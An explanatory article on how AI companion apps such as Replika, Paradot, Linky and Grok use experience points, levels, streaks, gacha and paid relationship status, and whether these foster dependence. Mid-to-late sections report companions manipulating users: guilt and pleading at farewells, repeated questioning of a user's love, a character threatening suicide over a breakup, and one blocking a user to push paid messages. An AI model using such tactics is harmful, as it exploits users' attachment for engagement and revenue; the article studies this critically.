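# Experience points, levels and relationship status in AI companion apps

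## How do points, levels and relationship status work in Replika?

A companion app's main product is an ongoing simulated relationship with an AI character. The user names the character, chooses its looks, talks to it by text or voice, and returns to the same character the next day. Replika, which the company Luka, Inc. launched in 2017, is one of the best known. Tasnim Rödder recounts in MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) that Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, started coding a chatbot to replace her best friend after he died in a car accident in 2015. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Replika had more than 25 million users by 2023. In June 2026, Luka described Replika on the App Store as "the AI to do life with", an adults-only product with text chat, calls, image generation and a customizable avatar.

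Replika also awards experience points (XP), a running count borrowed from role-playing games, and converts them into numbered levels. This is gamification, the use of game elements such as points and levels in a product that is not a game. Chen (2023), in *Gamification in Marketing to Increase Customer Retention*, treats it as a marketing tool that raises engagement and loyalty. Gamification is one kind of persuasive design, which is meant to change what users do, in this case to make them return, talk longer or pay.

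Unlike "dark pattern", neither term is an accusation. Both apply to a running app that awards a badge for a week of training, and the runner may want that. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps, follows Mathur and colleagues in defining a dark pattern as an interface that changes the available choices, or manipulates the flow of information, to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. To call a level counter a dark pattern by that definition, a critic has to show that it harms the user, not only that it keeps people talking.

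### Earning points and levels

According to Luka's help page on Replika XP, as of July 2026, users earn XP by chatting, and they earn more the more they talk, with no daily limit. As XP adds up, the level rises, and higher levels unlock rewards. Luka does not state there how much XP a message earns or how much a level requires.

Luka announced XP and levels in its Android release notes of August 26, 2019, which are collected in Apptopia's *Replika* listing. It promised that users would earn XP with every message and "level up" their relationship. Levels of some sort may be older, since an early reviewer on Product Hunt, in an undated review, mentions wanting to uninstall the app at level 3 and having a companion at level 13. There is little evidence of why Luka added the system. According to Time.Graphics' *Finding Its Voice*, a user-made timeline, Luka struggled to keep users after launch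 and then built a 30-day "emotional journey" with XP and daily missions, which improved retention. This is plausible, since game elements are usually meant to keep users, but the account doesn't come from the company.

Luka has since changed the system, according to the release notes on Apptopia. On April 6, 2022, it added new daily log-in rewards, with a special gift at the end of a streak of consecutive days of use. On August 30, 2024, it added a "level toggle" to the settings, presumably to hide the level number. On October 29, 2024, it announced "the removal of moods from levels" without explaining how the two had been connected.

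The number of points a message earned in earlier years is less certain. In an undated App Store review, someone who had used Replika since 2018 complained about a small box that popped up after each text to show the points. The figure sometimes dropped from 20 to 1, which the reviewer found misleading because it seemed to mean that the user had said something wrong. This drop would fit a rule under which points decrease after a certain amount of chat, or one under which the companion gets "tired". But the reviewer didn't know the rule, and Luka's release notes up to March 2025 mention neither a daily cap nor a tired companion. The only dated rule on this is the current statement that there are "no daily limits".

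### What does a level measure?

XP measures how much the user has talked, but Luka presents levels as stages in the companion's acquaintance with the user. According to Replika's help page about levels, the companion is getting to know the user in the early stages. Between levels 10 and 30, it may try different topics to find out what interests the user. By about level 30, it "really" starts to know the user better, and by level 50 it is usually well established and more consistent.

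Two features of the software could make this roughly true. The app stores facts about the user, and more conversation gives it more to store. Since October 2019, users have been able to see these facts in a section of the app. They can also edit or delete individual facts, according to Vodafone's *Replika* guide for parents. Feedback may also help. On a separate page about how Replika learns, Luka credits users' votes on messages and reactions to them, and does not mention XP. Both stored facts and feedback would tend to grow along with the points. On this reading, "level 50" is a fair indication of how well Replika knows the user, even though the points themselves don't cause it to learn.

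A user's level can be a very poor guide to how well the companion knows them. If every message earns XP, a user who types "ok" a thousand times will reach a high level while giving the app almost nothing to remember, and somebody who writes a few long, candid messages about their family will stay at a low one. Familiarity could also drop without the level falling. Luka warns that a companion may seem changed after an update and advises the user to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again, but mentions no fall in level during this period.

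The software may also read the level directly. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) privacy review reproduces a passage in which Luka describes the system as a mix of its own language model and scripted dialogue, and a script can easily check a number before it opens a new topic. The "different topics" of levels 10 to 30 would fit a companion with such a script or without one equally well. Mozilla's reviewers found no documentation explaining how the AI works. Two years earlier, *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* reported that its authors knew of no detailed explanation of how Luka had built the app. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a level-30 companion differs from a level-3 one because of its level or its stored memories, or whether users only perceive a difference because they have been told to expect one.

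In one Reddit post sampled in *Technically Love* (2026), a user asks what level a Replika must reach to "start becoming more realistic". *Impact of media dependence* (Yuan, Cheng and Duan, 2024) surveyed Replika users on Chinese platforms in late 2023. Of the 152 respondents who gave a usable level, 121 were at level 10 or below, and the highest was at level 167. The paper concludes from this that most users have no strong intimacy with their companions, but the figures only support the claim that most of these respondents hadn't chatted very much. In the same survey, the full sample of 428 scored above average on emotional interaction with the chatbot.

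Luka ends its XP page by telling users that more interaction means "a happier Replika with a better mood", and the Replika help center files its XP articles under the heading "Replika Mood & XP". The *Replika* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes the mood as depending on what users say, how often they communicate, and how many gifts or coins they give. Luka removed moods from levels in 2024, so mood may now depend less on interaction, but the help page still made the claim about a happier Replika almost two years later. That claim may be accurate if a mood is just a profile label that software sets to "happy" when the message count goes up. Luka has published nothing that gives a reason to think anything is happier in the ordinary sense. Still, the claim can make users who are fond of the character feel that a week of little contact is something like neglect.

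### Coins, gems and the shop

Users earn coins each time they reach a new level, and the amount rises every ten levels. In Replika's *Gems &amp; Coins*, Luka gives the example of level 3, which earns every user 20 coins and subscribers some gems as well. Gems are the scarcer currency. Users can buy them with real money, even without a subscription, and convert them into coins, but coins alone won't buy certain rare items, as Luka explains in Replika's *What are Coins &amp; Gems*. In April 2024, the App Store's *Replika* page listed packs ranging from a $0.99 "pouch" to a $19.99 "duffel bag".

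Users also collect a reward each day they open the app. On the seventh consecutive day they receive a surprise item from the shop, and the count starts again. Luka has also added quests, small tasks such as decorating the companion's room, exchanging photos or reaching a new level. Finishing them earns coins, gems and gifts "hidden in mysterious spheres", as Luka wrote when announcing them on the Replika blog. Hwb's *Replika*, the Welsh government's guide for families, describes quests as a way to "gamify" the chats.

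Replika's shop sells clothes, hairstyles and furniture. Users can also buy personality traits and interests for their companion with coins or gems, and switch them on or off afterwards, as Luka explains in *How do I buy things*. All purchases are non-refundable. A user can earn XP by talking, reach a level, collect coins and spend them on making the companion more to their taste, without paying anything. Users can therefore gain closeness partly through points, in the sense that the companion's personality suits them better.

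### Relationship status is a separate purchase

Users choose the relationship status themselves by tapping the companion's name and then the "Relationship" option just below the XP level. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists four statuses as of July 2026. "Friend" keeps the chat casual, "romantic partner" allows romantic conversation, and "Sister/Brother" aims for a sibling's warmth. Choosing "mentor" tells the companion that the user is working on goals and wants encouragement. "Friend" is free, while the other three require a Replika Pro subscription.

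Relationship status does not depend on XP. Luka's instructions don't mention a required level, and a reporter for Fortune (2022) had to state a desired relationship status on the sign-up form, before exchanging any messages. As documented, a subscriber can have a romantic partner on the first evening, while a free user at level 100 still has a friend. Level and status are easy to confuse because they appear next to each other on the screen, and because Luka's 2019 announcement used "levelling up the *relationship*" to refer to the points.

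Two weeks later, on September 9, 2019, Luka introduced Pro, from $4.99 a month, and promised users that chatting, their progress and "your relationship will ALWAYS BE FREE". The option to choose a type of relationship did not appear in the release notes until October 5. By December 2022, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, friend was the only free status, and partner, spouse, sibling and mentor all cost money. Luka kept its promise if "relationship" meant levels, which are still free, but a user who took the word in its everyday sense would have been surprised.

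The company's stated reason for charging is brief. On the April 2024 App Store page a free user complains of barely being able to kiss or cuddle the companion and of having no money for Pro. Luka replies that it moved romantic role-play and romantic options to Pro "because it is part of a change in relationship 'status'". This explains one paywall by pointing to another. It doesn't say why status should cost money in the first place, although the obvious answer, that people will pay for it, needs no document. (The reply concerns who pays for romance, a separate matter from Luka's temporary removal of erotic role-play in 2023.)

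Replika's prices have varied. *Alignment Is Not Enough* lists the relationship features at $19.99 a month as of 2023. In April 2024, the App Store page listed monthly plans at $7.99 and $14.99 and yearly plans at $49.99 and $69.99, without explaining how the cheaper and more expensive plans differed. In March 2025, Replika's in-app products of all kinds ranged from $0.99 to $299.99 on Google Play.

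In August 2026, the first benefit listed on Replika's help page about Pro was still the option to set the relationship status to romantic partner. Next came "unblurred" messages and photos, including romantic selfies, and further down were voice messages, role-play during calls and premium voices. Luka also told subscribers on that page that levelling up would bring them features such as image generation, so points have some effect on what a paying user can do, though not on the relationship status.

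### Fixed and unpredictable rewards

Critics often compare points and streaks to slot machines, but whether the comparison fits depends on how the app gives out rewards. In a hypothetical example, App A gives 10 XP for every message, while App B gives each message a one-in-ten chance of earning 100 XP. Both average 10 XP per message (0.1 × 100 = 10).

Users experience the two apps differently. App A's reward is fixed, meaning it follows every action or a known number of actions. After ten messages, every user has exactly 100 XP and can work out how many more messages the next level will take. App B's reward is unpredictable. After ten messages, about 35% of users have no XP (0.9 to the power of 10), about 39% have 100 XP, and the remaining 26% have 200 or more. Users can't predict which message will earn XP, and a run of failures doesn't make the next message more likely to succeed.

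Replika's XP, as Luka documents it, works like App A's, and so do the coins at each level. The seventh-day gift and the quest spheres are a mixed case, since the user knows what will trigger the reward but not what it will contain. A payout that follows a strict rule will still look random to a user who hasn't been told the rule, as the old complaint about points falling from 20 to 1 shows. In 2026 Luka also began advertising proactive check-ins, messages that come "when it matters, not just when you open the app", and users can't know in advance when that will be.

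## How do other companion apps tie closeness to points and payment?

Dating simulation games turned affection into a score long before companion apps did. In Konami's *Tokimeki Memorial*, released in Japan in 1994, the player spends three years of high school trying to win over a classmate. The Strong, an American museum of play, credits it with bringing the genre to casual players and reports that it sold more than a million copies by 1996. To date a particular girl at the end, the player must meet her criteria, such as a high athletics score. Richards's *Tokimeki Memorial Girl's Side* describes how the 2002 version, which has a heroine, scores conversation too. Each choice adds or subtracts points, and the total decides the ending. If the heroine's opinion of a film differs from her date's, he is unhappy, so players commonly save the game before a date and reload it after a wrong answer.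 Some later games show the result on screen in messages like "Piper liked that", an example from Brierley-Beare's *The Language of Digital Love*. Critics complained that such rewards mechanize relationships well before anyone said the same of chatbots. Unlike these games, Replika has no ending and no way to fail, since its XP goes up whatever the user says.

Replika is also unusual in that it separates levels from relationship status, which users get by subscribing. In several other apps, reaching a higher level unlocks a closer relationship.

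### How the five-app audit worked

The widest comparison is the audit by Rauh and colleagues, who started from a list of more than 130 apps. They kept the apps from an existing market survey that were available on Google Play, and added others they found by searching the Irish and British stores for "ai companion" in November 2025. Among the apps that explicitly simulate relationships and let users customize the character, they chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

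One researcher followed a script in each app and recorded the screen. In the first round, they opened an account and created a character. In the second, they explored what was available before subscribing, including settings, shops, mini-games and image generation, and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features, and cancelled. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived.

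The whole team annotated the first round to learn the method. In later rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently, then met to compare results. They worked in pairs to catch more and did not aim for full agreement. Of the resulting 575 annotations, 171 concern anthropomorphism, meaning design that makes the character seem human, and 276 concern dark patterns: 87 in how the apps present information, 100 in how they present choices, and 89 in an open category for anything else.

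An annotation records what a researcher saw, not whether it affected users. Apps with more screens also give annotators more to find. The researcher was a new user in every app, so the audit doesn't show what happens at higher levels, such as whether each one takes much longer to reach than the last. The researchers call the audit a snapshot from November 2025 and expect the apps to keep changing.

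### When a higher level opens a closer relationship

Replika, Linky and Paradot all had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a particular character. Rauh and colleagues report that certain actions raise the level and that new levels unlock features such as increased "intimacy". Their description covers the three apps together and doesn't list which features each level unlocks.

Paradot calls its score "relationship points". Users earn points to raise their level, but the researchers also recorded sudden level-ups that the app did not explain. When this happens, users can't tell whether the app is rewarding the length of the conversation, the number of visits or something they said, and they could easily conclude that the character has warmed to them.

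Paradot also sells something like closeness. Its subscription pitch promises a companion that is "smarter, more emotionally aware". In one recording, the app announced that it was creating memories of the conversation, but when the researcher clicked to see them, it showed a pitch to upgrade.

The Chinese app XingYe, which launched in September 2023, comes closer to a full role-playing game. In *Gamifying intimacy*, Ge and Hu (2025) studied it through autoethnography, using their own experience as data. Between May 2024 and January 2025, one of them talked to XingYe's characters every day, for at least two hours a session, keeping a journal and saving the conversations. Repeated interaction earned "affection points", which unlocked cosmetic upgrades and new branches of a character's story. Progress depended on consistency rather than skill, so users didn't have to work out what a character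 wanted to hear, which is the main difficulty of a dating simulation.

Ge and Hu call this the "gamification of intimacy", a design that makes affection efficient, quantifiable and oriented towards achievement. Users can see how far the relationship has advanced and can move it along by repeating tasks, much as a player levels up a character in a video game. Ge and Hu acknowledge that this gives users a kind of control, since the next stage is predictable in a way that people are not. They also suggest that users may come to see a missed day as a personal failure. That is plausible, but two researchers' journals can't establish how many users feel this way. The description of XingYe's mechanics is more reliable than the account of their effects on users.

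Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, but its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, added companion characters to it in July 2025. Most of the attention went to Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Social Media Today reported at launch that users had to reach a certain relationship level before sexual content became available. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* describes flirtation from the opening line and, before long, a suggestion to "do something racy", so the level requirement apparently applied to explicit material but not to flirting.

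Several months later, testers for Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), an assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that users could raise the relationship level by spending time talking to the companion or by doing things it "likes". Dating simulations have long used the second method. It may have mattered more than talking time at launch, when, according to a user's complaint reproduced by the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, ordinary conversation didn't move Ani's on-screen affection meter and only flirting did. Fan guides assign points to particular kinds of remark, but no reliable outlet has confirmed their numbers.

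Accounts differ on whether Grok's companions required payment. Tom's Guide found them free in the iPhone app at launch, while a description by Grok, quoted in Social Media Today, called them a feature for subscribers. Common Sense Media reported that full access was a premium feature by January 2026. A user could therefore pay for access and still have to raise their level by talking to the companion.

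It is unclear whether Grok still has these levels or the streaks described below. Common Sense Media finished testing on January 22, 2026, and there is no later reliable check of either.

### Rewards for coming back

The three apps in the audit with relationship levels, Replika, Linky and Paradot, also gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the paid plans too.

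Linky went furthest in rewarding activity. It set new tasks daily, gave users currency for enabling notifications, and rewarded them for following the company on TikTok or YouTube. Its leaderboards ranked users by how much they used a range of features, which has little to do with closeness to any one character. Rauh and colleagues also received dozens of notifications a day from Linky, most of them suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens.

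Grok's companions had streaks, and keeping one going unlocked clothing for the character. A streak puts more pressure on the user than a plain daily reward. A user who misses day 20 of a daily reward loses only that day's coins, but missing day 20 of a streak also erases the previous 19 days of progress. Common Sense Media compares Grok's levels and streaks with features of social media, mobile games and online gambling. The comparison with mobile games fits well. The gambling comparison is weaker, at least for the rewards Common Sense Media describes, because a user who keeps the streak going gets the clothing without needing luck.

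### Gacha

Gacha is a random draw for virtual items of varying rarity, which users pay for with money or with currency they have earned. The name comes from Japanese toy vending machines. In Linky, users could spend in-app currency to draw cards, and the app's game center included slot-machine mini-games. Rauh and colleagues describe the card draws as explicit gambling mechanisms, although their annotators disagreed about whether the lack of a warning on such features was itself a dark pattern. Ge and Hu report that XingYe also had card draws, some for rare character cards.

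Neither study gives the odds. If a card turned up in 1% of draws, a user would need 100 draws on average to get it. About 37% of users would still not have the card after 100 draws (0.99^100), and about 13% would not have it after 200. No number of draws is certain to be enough unless the company builds in a guarantee.

All five apps in the audit had an in-app currency, which makes the cost harder to see. Users who buy a pack often have some left over, which gives them a reason to come back and spend it.

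The random draws seem to be mostly for collectibles, while closeness comes from points. This helps explain how XingYe can, in Ge and Hu's account, make intimacy predictable and yet keep users engaged through unpredictability. Affection points build up steadily, but the cards are random and the characters' replies are hard to predict, partly because they depend on settings that only a character's creator can see.

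XingYe users can also design characters and sell them to one another for virtual tokens. Ge and Hu argue that the buyer gets ready-made intimacy and skips the work of building a relationship. The buyer does skip the design work, but presumably still has to earn affection points, which come from repeated interaction.

### Apps without relationship levels

Nomi had no games, levels or shop. Users described their companion in free text, and a subscription let them create more than one. The audit's three dark-pattern categories add up to 50 annotations for Nomi and 51 for Paradot, which had points, levels and daily rewards. HiWaifu had 53, Linky 59 and Replika 63. These totals are too rough to rank the apps, but they suggest that points and levels are not the main source of manipulative design, and that an app without them has plenty of other ways to push users.

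A companion character can also plead with a user to stay without any point system. When a researcher sent a message about unsubscribing and deleting the app, the Nomi character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and wrote that it would miss the user deeply. Linky's character asked why the user would do that, and HiWaifu's wrote a slightly guilt-inducing message but then walked away. Rauh and colleagues do not treat these single replies as a systematic test.

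HiWaifu, a free app built around anime characters and role-play, had no relationship levels either. It rewarded users with currency for exploring features, inviting friends and creating characters that became popular. It also showed an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, however long they had known the character.

### Is a level gate a dark pattern?

The annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 items in the open category, or 12%, twice the average rate of 6%. Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because they used the category for cases they were unsure about. The disputed items included currency for inviting friends, certain advertisements, and locking features behind levels. For these, the annotators disagreed about when a common way of keeping users engaged becomes manipulative.

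A screen recording can't settle that question because it doesn't show whether the feature harms the user. Users' reviews might have helped, but Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 Google Play reviews for broad categories such as "choice architecture", not for complaints about levels.

A level that unlocks affection, unlike one that unlocks a familiar game reward such as a virtual sofa, uses the user's fondness for the character to keep them going. The case against this is stronger when, as in Paradot, the user can't see what earns the next level. Rauh and colleagues also argue that gamification contradicts the claim that these apps let people practice realistic social interaction. This seems right for an app like XingYe, where the relationship advances if the user turns up often enough. The argument is weaker where levels only bring coins or clothes and don't change the conversation.

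The table below sorts the apps by how users get things. "None reported" means the researchers or testers described no such feature, so the app may still have one.

| App | Earned through use | Bought with money or currency | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | XP, levels, coins, daily rewards | Romantic, sibling and mentor status; shop items | Surprise gifts |
| Linky | Relationship levels, daily rewards, currency from tasks | Subscription, currency | Gacha cards, slot-machine games |
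| Paradot | Relationship points, levels, daily rewards | Subscription, currency, shop items | None reported |
| HiWaifu | Currency for exploring, inviting and creating | Subscription, currency, chat decorations | None reported |
| Nomi | None reported | Subscription, extra companions, currency | None reported |
| XingYe | Affection points, story branches, cosmetic upgrades | Characters made by other users | Gacha cards |
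| Grok companions | Relationship levels, clothing from streaks | Full access | None reported |

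## Do these mechanics make users dependent?

Critics of companion apps argue that points and levels contribute to emotional dependence. A user is emotionally dependent if they find it hard to rely less on a companion even when that reliance causes distress or crowds out other things. Heavy use alone doesn't count, so someone who enjoys chatting with a Replika for two hours every evening but can easily skip a busy week isn't dependent.

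Critics argue that points reward talking, so users talk more, and that levels build up over months, so stopping feels like a loss. They say points and levels carry more emotional weight than a puzzle game score because they track a relationship with a character the user is fond of. They add that the company earns money from users who stay, so it has little reason to change the design. Rauh and colleagues make this commercial point most bluntly, describing relationship levels as incentives to simulate a relationship, with monetization as the end goal, but their audit didn't test effects on users.

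### How well does each step hold up?

Points plausibly make users talk more, since that is their purpose. Ordinary usage data can't easily show this, because a Replika level is itself a measure of talking. Suppose a survey found that users above level 50 were twice as attached to their companions as users below level 10. It couldn't show whether levels had made users attached or attached users had talked more and so earned more XP. The user-made timeline credits XP with improving Replika's retention, but it also says Luka added daily missions along with the XP, so it can't show which change was responsible.

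The claim about loss rests on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. This applies well to streaks but less well to Replika's levels. Luka has published no rule that removes XP for inactivity, so someone who stops for a month should return to the same level. They lose it only if they delete the account or move to a competitor, where they start from the beginning. If levels make users dependent, they should therefore do more to discourage quitting for good than taking a week off.

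Apps have other ways to discourage a week off. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps in their audit used some form of "playing by appointment", a dark pattern in which the app sets the schedule for the user's visits. The apps without daily rewards sent notifications, or had the character express worry after an absence.

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). But a user who talks more doesn't necessarily pay more. If a free user chats all day, the company presumably pays for the computing power and earns nothing unless that user sees advertisements or eventually subscribes.

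The remaining claim is that a simulated partner gives the count emotional meaning. There is good evidence that users become attached to these characters, but much less evidence that the count contributes to that attachment.

### What users describe

In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues looked for mental health harms among Replika users on Reddit. They searched the main Replika forum for words such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack" and analyzed 582 posts from June 2017 to April 2021. Of these, 218 described harmful experiences and 144 described positive ones; some described both. These figures don't give a rate of harm among users, because the researchers searched specifically for posts about mental health.

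Users who became dependent on Replika felt that it had needs of its own and that it was their job to meet them. One felt guilty about not talking to the companion enough and imagined her sitting by the phone, waiting. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having raised a depressed Replika, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. The app encouraged this, since companions often said they had been lonely and had missed the user. Laestadius and colleagues argue that this sense of responsibility makes dependence on Replika different from dependence on other technology and closer to an unhealthy human relationship.

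The paper never mentions XP, points or levels, but this is limited evidence against the critics. A user who stayed up late to reach level 30 would be in the sample only if their post also used one of the search terms. More than half of the study period came before Luka announced XP in August 2019, and the paper doesn't compare posts from before and after the announcement. Still, in the explanations the paper reports, these users said they couldn't leave because of guilt, loneliness and the companion's apparent needs, not lost progress. XP could add to that guilt through Luka's claim about "a happier Replika", but the study offers no evidence for or against this.

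For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers did not have to rely on memory alone. Companions escalated relationships, asked for care and ended nearly every message with a question. One user said that her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. Another told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. In the most extreme case, a character on Character.AI threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up.

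Chen and Hiniker write that companions were quick to "level-up" relationships, but they mean escalation in conversation, such as a marriage proposal. They did not study numbered levels. Five of the 16 participants had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which have no relationship levels. The companion that expressed worry about the tired student was ChatGPT.

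One interview connects emotional pressure to money. When a user of the app BIMOBIMO argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. The study had 16 participants, some recruited because they had posted publicly about their experiences, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

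### What experiments have tested

Unlike interviews and forum posts, experiments can separate the effect of an app from the kind of person who chooses it, because researchers assign people to different versions at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers made five versions of a Llama language model, ranging from cold and formal to very "relationship-seeking", by adjusting its internal activity. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a bond with the user.

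In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

On a 100-point scale, people who used relationship-seeking versions of an AI reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interest in AI companionship in future, than people who used relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging at the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to emotional health or to loneliness and social connection.

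About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call wanting without liking and treat as an early sign of dependency. The effect was modest, with about one extra case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern also falls short of full dependence, since "wanting" here meant sadness at the end of a chat, and participants were following a research schedule, not struggling to cut down.

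The memory result is relevant to levels because Luka presents a high level as a sign that the companion knows the user well. Giving the model access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants noticed it. The warmer versions seemed more personalized even to people whose model had no such access. A companion's manner can apparently make users feel known whether or not it remembers anything, so a user at a high level may feel well understood for reasons that have little to do with how much the companion has stored about them.

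De Freitas and colleagues looked only at how apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first ran 200 short conversations in each of six apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side, and ended each one with a farewell. Flourish, a wellness app, never replied manipulatively. In the other five apps, 37% of replies used guilt, pressure, a teasing hint or similar tactics. The figure for Replika was 31%, and each Replika conversation used a new profile. Replika therefore used these tactics after only a few messages, when the simulated user could have earned hardly any XP.

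In the follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a custom-built companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, is large partly because the baseline was close to zero, and the difference in time was less than a minute and a half.

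Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Guilt may still matter, since people are unlikely to feel very guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. In a later experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, which suggests that pressure can drive users away as well as keep them.

Neither team varied points, levels or streaks. Both changed how the chatbot talked, and this was enough to make users sadder at parting or delay their leaving. Levels are therefore not necessary for these effects, but they could still add to them. A progress bar is probably more effective when a companion has just said it missed the user than it would be in ordinary software.

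### When Luka changed the companions

In February 2023, Luka added filters and scripted responses that restricted erotic role-play in Replika. For *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analyzed 111 Reddit posts from 2023 and 2024, along with more than 4,400 comments, and found much sadness and anger about the change. To many users, the companion's personality also seemed different, and it could be cold or forgetful. One user described feeling love, hatred and bitterness towards what Replika had become. Others called the distress that followed new versions "post update blues".

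Some of the anger was about payment. One user accused Luka of using blurred messages behind a paywall to lure people into romance, who then found that the app filtered anything beyond kissing and hugging. On Reddit, Luka defended its content rules by citing safety and the requirements of Apple's and Google's app stores. Some users replied that Luka was protecting its business, and several tried to recreate their companions in other apps.

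According to users in the study by Laestadius and colleagues, a similar episode had occurred in late 2020, when Luka moved many free features into the Pro subscription little more than a year after promising to keep the relationship free. Users who couldn't afford Pro wrote about losing friends and partners, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

Both episodes are strong evidence that some users were deeply attached to their companions and that Luka could change those companions overnight, but weak evidence about the effect of levels. Users with high levels had talked to their companions a lot, but their level gave them no say in how the companion would behave after the next update. If anything, they had more to lose than other users.

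### Play, comfort and loneliness that came first

Some users presumably enjoy levelling up for its own sake, as people do in other games. It is part of why they use the app, and calling it manipulation seems condescending. Users who dislike seeing their level can apparently hide it. These are good replies to the claim that levels are harmful in general, but they don't help users who keep their level visible because they have started to feel responsible for it.

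Companion apps also give some users real comfort. In the posts collected by Laestadius and colleagues, several suicidal users said that talking to Replika had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". Henriksen and colleagues quote a user with few close relationships who rarely received physical affection and found even a simulated hug meaningful. The comfort may not last, though. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports research that points to short-term relief and possible harm later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions improved people's mood right after a chat, but the benefit shrank over the month. However, that sample represented the general population, and people with nobody else to talk to may gain more.

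Lonely people may also be more likely to become heavy users. Most of the lonely users in the Reddit posts said they had turned to Replika because they were already lonely. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. The Replika users were more depressed on average (4.2 against 3.1 on the survey's scale). They also scored higher on loneliness, but that difference was not statistically significant. A one-time survey can't show whether the depression came before the app, so comparing heavy Replika users with everyone else would be a poor test of what Replika does to people.

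Nomi's plea to a departing tester is also evidence against blaming levels alone, because the app has none. In the same audit, Replika's character was milder, asking what made the tester want to cancel their chats. Both replies fit the findings about farewells and general-purpose chatbots. Banning relationship levels would leave most of the behavior described in this section unchanged.

### An experiment on the levels themselves

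Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same companion and randomly choosing who can see the levels. The app would count XP for both groups and give them the same coins and gifts, so that any difference between them came from the visible number and level-up messages rather than the rewards. Researchers could also randomly assign the companion to either accept goodbyes or plead with users to stay, to see whether levels matter more when the character also seems needy, as the critics' argument predicts.

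The researchers would need to measure three things:

- **Use.** The app can log minutes and days directly, provided that people are free to talk as much as they like. Kirk and colleagues set the schedule themselves, so their trial couldn't show whether warmth makes people talk more.
- **Distress on stopping.** Everyone could take a planned week off and report how they felt. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has suitable survey questions, such as whether users feel a growing urge to use the companion, or expect to become restless or irritable without it.
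- **Time with other people.** A short daily diary would do. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomized experiment by Jiang and colleagues which found that, for some groups, investing in an AI companion drew time and energy away from human relationships. That experiment concerned companion use, not levels, but it suggests that this outcome is worth measuring.

The trial should be large, because levels probably have a smaller effect than the companion's whole personality. If distress scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, each group would need roughly 270 people (15.7 × (25/6)²) for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, about the size Kirk and colleagues found for warmth. If levels had a third of that effect, each group would need about 2,450. The trial should also run for several months, because users at low levels have little progress to lose.

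Luka could do this most easily, because its app already has a setting that seems to hide the level, and the company could randomize the default for new users. Academics could build their own companion, as De Freitas and Kirk both did, but they would have trouble keeping thousands of volunteers interested for that long.

If people who saw their level talked more but found the week off no harder than those who didn't, levels would increase use without causing dependence. If they also found the week harder or saw less of their friends, the critics would be right that levels themselves cause dependence. If the two groups hardly differed, researchers should look instead at what the companion says.

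## What have lawmakers done about rewards for engagement?

American lawmakers have addressed rewards mainly in broader laws on companion chatbots, which also require operators to disclose that the character is artificial and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. California considered a rule on rewards in 2025 but dropped it. At least five other states passed one in 2026. These five rules protect only minors, and in four of the states an app could probably still award a fixed number of points per message.

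### How California dropped its rule

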